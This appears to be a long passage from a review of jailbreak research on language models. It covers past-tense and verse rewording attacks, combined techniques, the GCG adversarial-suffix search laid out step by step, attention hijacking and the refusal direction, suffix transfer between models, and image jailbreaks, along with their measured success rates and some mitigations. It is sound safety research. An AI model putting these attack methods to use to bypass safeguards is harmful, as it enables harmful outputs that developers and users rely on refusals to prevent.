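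| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

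GPT-4 was the judge except in the column marked "stricter", where it was Llama-3 70B. Repetition explains only part of the effect, because a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. The attack succeeded least often against Llama-3 8B, but that model had extra instructions encouraging it to refuse. It succeeded most often against R2D2, which its developers had trained against optimised attack strings.

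The future-tense results show that changing the tense does not fully explain the effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in particular was far more willing to answer questions about the past than about the future. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may see questions about the past as less harmful than questions about plans, or that safety training may have included more requests about hypothetical events than about past ones.

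They tested whether mismatched generalization explained the attack by changing the training data. If the attack works because safety training left out past-tense requests, adding some should stop it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the new training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%.

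This is stronger evidence than assigning the attack to a category, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the result changed too. But the model may have become more likely to refuse any question about the past, rather than learning to recognise the harmful ones. Testing it on harmless historical questions would help show which happened.

The result also shows how little the theory can predict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. Someone who knew only that safety training fails on unfamiliar forms would probably have expected the opposite, since a new language looks like a bigger change than a new tense. They suggest that models represent an idea similarly across languages but not across tenses. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

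OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, were also vulnerable. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, although many of the answers were less specific and would have been less useful to an attacker.

### Requests written as verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine companies on harmful requests written in verse. Twenty handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The paper gives no success rate for the same requests in prose, so its larger experiment is a better test of the effect of verse. In that experiment, the model DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 standard test requests into verse using one fixed set of instructions. Average success rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, with one response per request.

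| Model | Prose | Converted to verse | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2% | 5% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 23% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 77% | 95% |

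The GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted best. Haiku was the only one of the 25 models that gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose. Three of the 25 also judged all the responses, including their own. These judges could count a response as unsafe just for going along with a harmful request, so the figures may include answers that are of no practical use.

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted attacks written in verse better than larger ones from the same company. They suggest that small models may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to, which would resemble GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to read Base64. Their results only partly support a link between size and vulnerability. The attacks succeeded more often on larger GPT-5 models, but gpt-oss-20b was more vulnerable than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than Qwen3-Max.

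Members of the same group later tested which features of verse matter. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) removed features such as rhyme or metre from poems that had worked on the open model Qwen3-14B, and added them to prose requests that the model had refused. Each test used 30 pairs of prompts. No single feature was responsible for the poems' success. Removing rhyme made 5 of 30 successful poems fail, and adding it made 7 of 30 failed prose requests succeed.

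In those seven cases, the cause was word choice rather than rhyme. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that usually trigger a refusal. When they put the explicit words into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes did change consistently. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen a similar pattern with their past-tense attack, which did worse on topics such as harassment, where requests tend to contain telltale words.

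These results suggest that models rely too much on certain words to recognise harm, which is a narrower explanation than mismatched generalization. It is also easier to disprove, because if it is right, plain prose without those words should work nearly as well as a poem. Sorokoletova and colleagues think unusual style also contributes. Length might matter too, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. All the tests were on one model.

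They also checked whether Qwen3-14B failed to detect that the request was a poem. It did detect this, since simple classifiers could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time using only the model's attention patterns, which record how much each new word draws on earlier ones. But the same patterns predicted whether the answer would be harmful only about 66% of the time.

In a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful material in short stories and asked models for a literary analysis. They report 71.3% success across 26 models, though several of their tables give this figure for the ten most successful of 40 stories. They first attribute the success of verse mainly to mismatched generalization and that of stories mainly to competing objectives, then conclude that both causes probably operate in both attacks. If so, few observations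 would favour one explanation over the other.

### Combining techniques that fail alone

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) examines whether a model that resists three techniques separately can also resist them together. The techniques are a format that contrasts good and bad answers, an expert role, and a request for the model to rate its own confidence. The paper tests only gpt-oss-20b, with ten prompts in each of seven harm categories.

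| Techniques | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 14.3% |
| Contrast and expert role | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 42.9% |
| Contrast and self-rating | 71.4% |
| All three | 71.4% |

The rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is less informative than it looks, because the table counts categories, and the attack succeeded in five of the seven instead of one. Adding the expert role to the best pair made no difference. Shida and colleagues give no separate results for the expert role or the self-rating, so self-rating alone might have done nearly as well.

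Shida and colleagues argue that the combination overloads the model's reasoning about which instructions to obey. They present this as support for mismatched generalization, because the model had learned to resist each technique but not the combination. They did not measure overload or compare the attack with an equally complicated prompt that lacked these techniques. Competing objectives would explain the result just as well, since they classify educational framing under competing objectives and describe their contrast format as a form of educational framing.

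The 2023 results allow a rough check on whether combining techniques adds anything. On GPT-4, prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded separately on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on

$$1-(0.78\times0.75\times0.66)\approx 61\%$$

of requests. The combined prompt worked on 56%, so an attacker with three attempts might have done about as well by trying the techniques one at a time. On Claude, the same calculation gives 48%, and the combined prompt reached 66%, so combining them may have helped there. Successes are unlikely to be fully independent, because some requests are harder than others.

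### A taxonomy based on training data

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to make the two causes more precise by defining them in terms of training data. Let $P$ be the text used in pretraining, and let $H$ and $R$ be the helpful and harmful responses in the data that teach the model people's preferences. Their definitions amount to the following:

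- Competing objectives concern $H\cap R$, where a response is both helpful and harmful and training pulls in two directions.
- Mismatched generalization concerns the part of $P$ outside $H\cup R$, which preference training never reached.
- Lack of robustness, a third cause that they added, concerns parts of $R$ with too few examples, where a small change to a prompt can get past the model's training.

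They class attacks that use more than one of these weaknesses as mixed, and they put "Jailbroken" in that class.

These definitions could remove the circularity. Before testing an attack, a researcher with the training data could check whether it covered that type of request. But companies rarely publish that data, and Peláez-González and colleagues did no such check. They sorted published attacks by how they work, which still leaves room for judgement. For example, they put attacks that write the start of the model's answer for it under mismatched generalization, while Wei and colleagues put attacks that ask the model to write a similar opening itself under competing objectives. Both attacks rely on the model continuing an answer that has begun by agreeing.

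The added category, lack of robustness, does cover a kind of jailbreak that fits the original two causes poorly. The strings that GCG's search adds to a request usually look meaningless, so they give the model no obvious reason to help, and the request itself stays in plain English. The category attributes the weakness to thin coverage in the training data, but it doesn't explain what such a string does inside the model.

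## Optimised suffixes examined inside the model

In 2023 researchers began using automated search to produce jailbreaks that add a short, apparently meaningless string, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a request. Many of the affected models have public weights, so researchers could look inside them to find out why the suffix works.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box search for such a suffix. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_H$ are the tokens of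 that opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y^*\mid x)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p(y^*_h\mid x,\,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{h-1}).$$

A lower loss means the model is more likely to open this way. Prefix injection relies on the same idea, but the attacker just asks for an agreeable opening. The opening has to restate the request because otherwise a suffix could lower the loss by replacing the request with a harmless one.

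An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only swap a token for a different one. GCG therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then checks the candidates properly:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens.
2. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement would lower the loss, and shortlist the best 256.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix, each with one randomly chosen token replaced from its shortlist.
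4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 500 times.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, chooses a single position at each step and tests replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, this small difference raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B produced an exact harmful sentence from 3% with AutoPrompt to 57% with GCG.

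Zou and colleagues added up the loss over 25 requests to make a suffix universal. One suffix made this way worked on 98% of 100 new requests with the open model Vicuna 7B, and another worked on 84% with Llama 2 7B. Later versions of GCG mainly change the loss, the starting point or the position of the string. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists several of these versions.

### Blocking and restoring the attack

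Some suffixes work on many requests even though the search used only one. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated why in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They ran GCG separately on each of 300 requests, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and kept suffixes from intermediate steps of the searches as well, for a total of 1,200. They paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

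A chatbot's software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's text to mark where the model's turn begins. The model therefore processes the request, the suffix and the template tokens, in that order, before it starts its answer. In a transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, information passes from one token to later ones only through attention. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens according to the weights. Researchers can test whether the information passing from one group of tokens to another matters by setting the attention weights between them to zero, a technique called attention knockout.

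Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the flow to the template tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking the direct flow to the opening of the answer made them fail only occasionally.

To test whether the suffix works only by producing an agreeable opening, with the model then continuing from it, the researchers wrote that opening into the answer themselves and repeated the knockout. For most suffixes, blocking the route to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail, so the suffix must do more than produce the opening.

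The researchers also tried to make failed attacks succeed. They matched 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the output for the first few tokens of the answer increased the number of successes only slightly.

Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the attack depends on the information that reaches the template tokens, because changing that information could both stop an attack and restore one. The copying experiment is less specific than the knockout because it transfers everything attention brought to those tokens, including information from the request. *From Stories to Features* (2026) also points to an early effect, since GCG suffixes had already shifted safety-related features at the last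 token before the answer in the models it examined.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. In a given layer, attention adds a vector $Y$ there, which is the sum of contributions $Y_i$ from the individual tokens. The dominance score of a part $T$, such as the suffix, is

$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in T}Y_i\big)\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

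The score measures how much of $Y$ comes from $T$, and the scores of all parts add to 1. In an invented example with two dimensions, the request contributes $(1,0)$, the suffix contributes $(3,4)$ and nothing else contributes. Then $Y=(4,4)$ and $\|Y\|^2=32$, so the suffix scores $28/32$, or 0.875, and the request scores 0.125.

Ben-Tov and colleagues call it "hijacking" when one part scores far higher than the rest. On 30 harmful requests, they compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, orders to begin with a greeting, and handwritten jailbreaks that demand agreement. Across the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind of text, and the request contributed unusually little. The handwritten jailbreaks scored much lower, so hijacking this strong seems to be a feature of GCG suffixes rather than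 of jailbreaks in general.

To relate hijacking to universality, the researchers averaged each suffix's dominance score over ten harmful requests. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between this average and universality was 0.55 in layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. Another 20 requests gave similar values. The first and last layers showed no correlation. The relationship also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so high scores were not just a result of the attack succeeding. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, another small open model, the correlation reached 0.62 in a sample of 100 suffixes.

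These correlations are moderate. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high scores, but a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers built the collection. Many suffixes came from intermediate steps of a GCG search, and hijacking grows as the search proceeds, so later suffixes could have been both more dominant and more universal for separate reasons.

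Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found attacks that the attention explanation fits less well. They used GCG to optimise strings placed before the request. On Llama 2 7B, these strings worked on 35% of requests, compared with 40% for suffixes. In most layers, attention during the successful attacks went mainly to the request. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening of the answer rather than from the template tokens, so their result doesn't contradict the knockout experiment, but it suggests that an optimised string can work without receiving most of the attention.

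### A more universal attack and a mitigation

If hijacking makes suffixes universal, a search that rewards hijacking should find more universal suffixes, and suppressing hijacking should make the suffixes fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested both predictions on three models.

For the attack, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the template tokens. They optimised each suffix against a single request, so the search took no more computation than ordinary GCG. For the mitigation, they found the largest 1% of attention weights between the user's text and the template tokens, and cut the corresponding contributions to a tenth. This requires neither retraining nor knowing where a suffix begins. They tested the mitigation on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% were successful attacks without it. They also checked the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice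 exam covering many subjects.

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average universality, ordinary GCG | 11.2% | 35.1% | 2.1% |
| Average universality, hijacking rewarded | 20.9% | 38.6% | 9.5% |
| Attack success, no mitigation | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Attack success, with mitigation | 9.3% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| MMLU accuracy, no mitigation | 56.7% | 57.5% | 67.3% |
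| MMLU accuracy, with mitigation | 55.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% |

The new attack helped most on Llama 3.1 8B, where average universality rose by a factor of 4.5. On Qwen the gain was small and the error ranges overlapped. The researchers also compared ten single-request searches with one search over all ten requests, which takes about the same amount of computation. When they rewarded hijacking, at least one of the ten single-request suffixes was more universal than the multi-request suffix in eight of nine trials, compared with five of nine for ordinary GCG.

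This is a modest case of principle transfer. The researchers worked out the explanation mainly on Gemma and used it to improve an attack on Llama, where ordinary GCG already worked to some extent. The improvement is also weaker evidence for the explanation than the knockout experiment, because starting an ordinary GCG search from a handwritten jailbreak, with no change to the loss, mostly produced similar gains. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute these gains to a head start in hijacking, but a working jailbreak might help the search in other ways.

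The mitigation reduced attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4 with little loss of accuracy. However, the attacker had optimised every suffix against an unprotected model. An adaptive attacker could run GCG with the mitigation switched on and might find suffixes that spread their influence over more attention weights. Many defences for image models failed once researchers attacked them this way.

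The largest of the three models has 8 billion parameters, and the detailed experiments used one with 2 billion. The mitigation also worked least well on the largest model. Hijacking may not play the same part in a much larger commercial chatbot, especially one that reasons at length before answering.

### The refusal direction

Hijacking explains how a suffix crowds out the request, but not why the model then stops refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already found a likely link. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as its activation. The researchers averaged the activations at the template tokens over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

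$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They calculated $r$ for each layer and template token, and kept the version that best controlled refusal. They called it the refusal direction. Adding $r$ to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. To remove it, they used

$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Models then answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Both interventions worked on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues also built a new jailbreak from this finding by editing a model's weights so that it can no longer represent the direction. Only someone who has the weights can use it.

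They then examined one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. One suffix on one model is weak evidence, but the much larger study by Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same shift in influence.

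Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later studies, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that many directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. The single direction is therefore better treated as a useful measurement than as a full account of refusal.

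### What makes a suffix work on new requests

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used the refusal direction to predict when a suffix will work. For each of four models, they made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human reviewer on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

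They calculated three quantities for each combination. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix. Suffix push measures how far the suffix reduces that activation:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=a_{\text{request}}\cdot r-a_{\text{request+suffix}}\cdot r.$$

Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. For example, if a suffix lowers the activation's component along a unit-length refusal direction from 6 to 2 and moves the activation sideways by 3, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

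For each model, the researchers fitted one logistic regression with all three quantities, allowing for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger than others. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
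| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 1.06 means the odds of success roughly triple, and 3.61 means they rise about 37-fold. Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. The effect of orthogonal shift was smaller and changed sign between models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

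The strength of suffix push is partly expected, because if activity along this direction makes a model refuse, a suffix that reduces that activity should make refusal less likely. The result confirms the link on a large scale but does not explain why some strings produce a bigger push than others.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these quantities changes the success rate. They had Vicuna reword each request ten times and checked whether versions less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. The correlations were in the predicted direction but very weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

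Next they added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. Success rose from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 combinations at the best of six settings, but stronger rewards reduced it below the original rate. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised success from 29 to 53 of 2,000 combinations. These gains are small in absolute terms, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results tends to exaggerate them. The regression is therefore much more useful for explaining which suffixes worked than for producing strong new ones.

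The researchers call all of this transfer, but most of it concerns universality, since the model stays the same and only the request changes. In a smaller analysis, they moved suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffix push on the target also predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few attacks worked in the other direction for them to find anything.

### When a jailbreak works on another model

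Zou and colleagues first drew attention to input transfer by trying GCG suffixes on commercial chatbots in 2023. The better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna models worked for about 34% of 388 requests on each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for only 2.6% on Claude 1. A suffix optimised on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, worked for 37.6% on Claude 1 but 1.8% on Claude 2. They suggested that the Vicuna-only suffixes did better on GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that transfer rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, a sign that the suffix was becoming too specific to the source models.

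Eddoubi and colleagues later tested suffixes on every pairing of five open models, using 100 requests. In the table, an attack counts as successful if it worked with the suffix either after the request or moved in front of it.

| Source model | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
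| Mistral 7B | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

Whether a suffix transferred depended more on the target model than on the model it was made on. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, while suffixes made on Llama 2 did better on Mistral and Vicuna than those from any other outside source. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, and described it as better transfer from a more resistant model to a less resistant one. Some of the high success rates on Mistral and Vicuna may reflect weak safety training rather than the suffixes themselves. Testing random strings on both models would help separate these explanations.

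Jailbreaks in ordinary language may transfer better. The method whose prompts transferred best in *SoK* exploits a tendency, shared by many chatbots, to continue an answer that has begun by agreeing. Defenders can use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a system that first runs a prompt on small models and gives their draft answers to a safety classifier. Compared with checking the prompt alone, this reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, though the benefit varied widely.

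Angell and colleagues looked for a general way to predict transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 requests and collected ten responses to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average StrongREJECT score over the ten responses, and its success as the highest score.

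To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly. The similarity of the models is the number of entries in both sets of lists, divided by the number in at least one. If the lists typically share half their entries, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure shouldn't simply detect that two models refuse the same things.

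The researchers then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Strength was always a good predictor for highly similar models and sometimes for dissimilar ones, so low similarity did not rule out transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The similarity measure is the same in both directions, and the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer, so it can't explain why suffixes transfer from Llama 2 to Vicuna but not from Vicuna to Llama 2.

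### Increasing similarity by distillation

Similar models often come from the same company and share training data, so the correlation does not show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues tested whether it does by using distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, on three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained the student, the source of the attacks, on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training, and never asked the target a harmful question.

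Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, is equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours per 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the target. This held for both the fixed collection of jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes optimised on the student, at every strength threshold the researchers tried.

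This is better evidence of a causal link than the original correlation, but it comes from only three pairs and one training setup. The researchers compared each student with itself before distillation, so the further training may have helped in other ways, such as by making the student a better source of attacks on any model. Training a student on a third model's answers would test that possibility.

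*One Leak Away* (2025) also found that simple classifiers could use a pretrained model's internal representations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version of that model. The predictions were correct about 75% of the time for versions of Llama 2 7B.

### Shared representations and gaps in safety training

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not only safety training's failure to cover unfamiliar inputs. Their main evidence is that a student model came to share more of the target's weaknesses after learning only from harmless answers. They recommend external safeguards such as separate classifiers.

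The result counts against the idea that a list of the requests used in safety training is enough to predict which jailbreaks work, but it doesn't rule out mismatched generalization. Safety training on one request affects other requests that the model represents similarly, so two models with similar representations would tend to have similar gaps in what their safety training covers. Distillation could then increase transfer by making the student's gaps more like the target's.

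*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how much the training data determines. The researchers used base models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of text. Each collection had three pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, making 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

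| What two models share | Average correlation between their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The correlations allow for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt. The second figure is lower than the first, which suggests that the data alone does not determine which jailbreaks work. A new pretraining run made much more difference than also changing the data. The gap was almost the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with examples from other public collections.

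Even the lowest correlation is 0.779, so the models had much in common whatever text they learned from. They shared an architecture and safety training, and some prompts were probably strong enough to work on almost any of them. The prompts that worked best on one model succeeded 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. Chang and colleagues did not compare internal representations, so their results don't show that representations caused the differences. However, they found that safety training can leave different weaknesses in models that learned from exactly the same text.

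This matters when a developer chooses jailbreaks as tests. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in their safety-training seed.

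## Image jailbreaks that fail to carry over between models

Many chatbots accept images alongside text, and an attacker can jailbreak one by optimising an image so that the chatbot answers harmful requests sent with it. In 2024, two groups found that these images almost never worked on a second model, although researchers had expected them to transfer.

### Why researchers expected transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, started from three findings: optimised images could make open vision-language models produce harmful text, adversarial images made on one classifier worked on others, and GCG suffixes made on open models had worked on commercial chatbots. A vision-language model contains both an image network and a language model, so it seemed likely to have the weaknesses of both.

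This is an argument by analogy, and it assumes that joining the two networks doesn't interfere with transfer. The usual design gives some reason for doubt. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each patch. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions. A small network called the connector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives tokens, and the language model reads them together with the user's text. For an image $x$ and a request $q$, the answer is

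$$L(P(E(x)),\,q),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector and $L$ the language model. Developers often start with an existing encoder and language model and train a connector to join them, so two models can share both large parts and still have different connectors. An attack on a classifier only has to fool something like $E$. A jailbreak image also has to pass through $P$ and change how $L$ treats the request.

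### Attacks on more than forty models

Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most came from Prismatic, a family that combines different encoders with different language models. They collected harmful requests $q_n$, paired each with a harmful answer $a_n$, and looked for one image that minimised

$$-\sum_{m}\sum_{n}\log p_m(a_n\mid q_n,\,x),$$

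where $m$ runs over the models under attack. The loss resembles GCG's, but with pixels the researchers could follow the gradient directly. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the answers were both harmful and useful.

The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made to attack, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. They then attacked three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it, and attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

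Images made to jailbreak one model failed on the others, but the method for making them worked on all 30 models when applied to each directly. A developer who tested only images made on other models would have missed how easy these models were to jailbreak.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also found that jailbreak images did not transfer to other models, this time using models with a different design. The Chameleon models they attacked have no connector. They convert an image into tokens from a fixed list and learn from text and images together from the start. The conversion involves rounding, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth stand-in, as Athalye and colleagues had done against image defences. With the stand-in, they found a working image for about 71% of requests. When they restored the real conversion,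 one version of the attack fell to 47.5% and the other to zero.

Niu and colleagues had earlier reported jailbreak images that transferred between open models, but they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates for requests sent without the image. Schaeffer and colleagues took one of the published examples, sent the same request to the same target model without the image, and got nearly the same answer.

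### How similar the models had to be

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for pairs of models so alike that transfer should work. They took four models that had started with identical encoders, language models and connectors. The only difference was that three were trained on extra data. An image made on the first model raised its harmfulness score to 87.5%, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made on a model after one pass through the data raised the score of the same model after three passes from about 30% to about 40%.

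In the most informative test, the two models again had the same starting parts, but the developers had trained the second model's connector alone before training it together with the language model. The image did not transfer at all, so sharing an encoder is not enough for transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the connector was the obstacle.

Images carried over better when they were built to attack many closely related models at once. The researchers attacked eight of nine such models with one image, then tested it on the ninth. It worked almost as well as a direct attack, unless the ninth was the model with the separately trained connector. However, an attacker rarely has eight models this similar to a commercial chatbot.

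They also suggested that the optimiser has too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has roughly $10^{100}$ possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. The optimiser can therefore find an image that fits the quirks of one model, or of eight at once, without finding anything the models have in common. That would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one. It can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial images for classifiers also have a vast number of possible versions and still transfer. But if it is part of the explanation, restricting the image should improve transfer more than attacking additional models does, which researchers could test.

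### Attacks on inputs and on representations

In a later paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general cause, based on where an attack acts. Data-space attacks change the input, which all models receive in the same form, while representation-space attacks change the numbers inside one model. They argued that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models arrange their internal numbers in a similar way.

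Their mathematical argument uses two networks that give identical outputs. The first turns an input $x$ into internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and applies weights $w$ to give the output $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second stores the same information as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and applies weights $Q^{T}w$. The two uses of $Q$ cancel, so any change to $x$ has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

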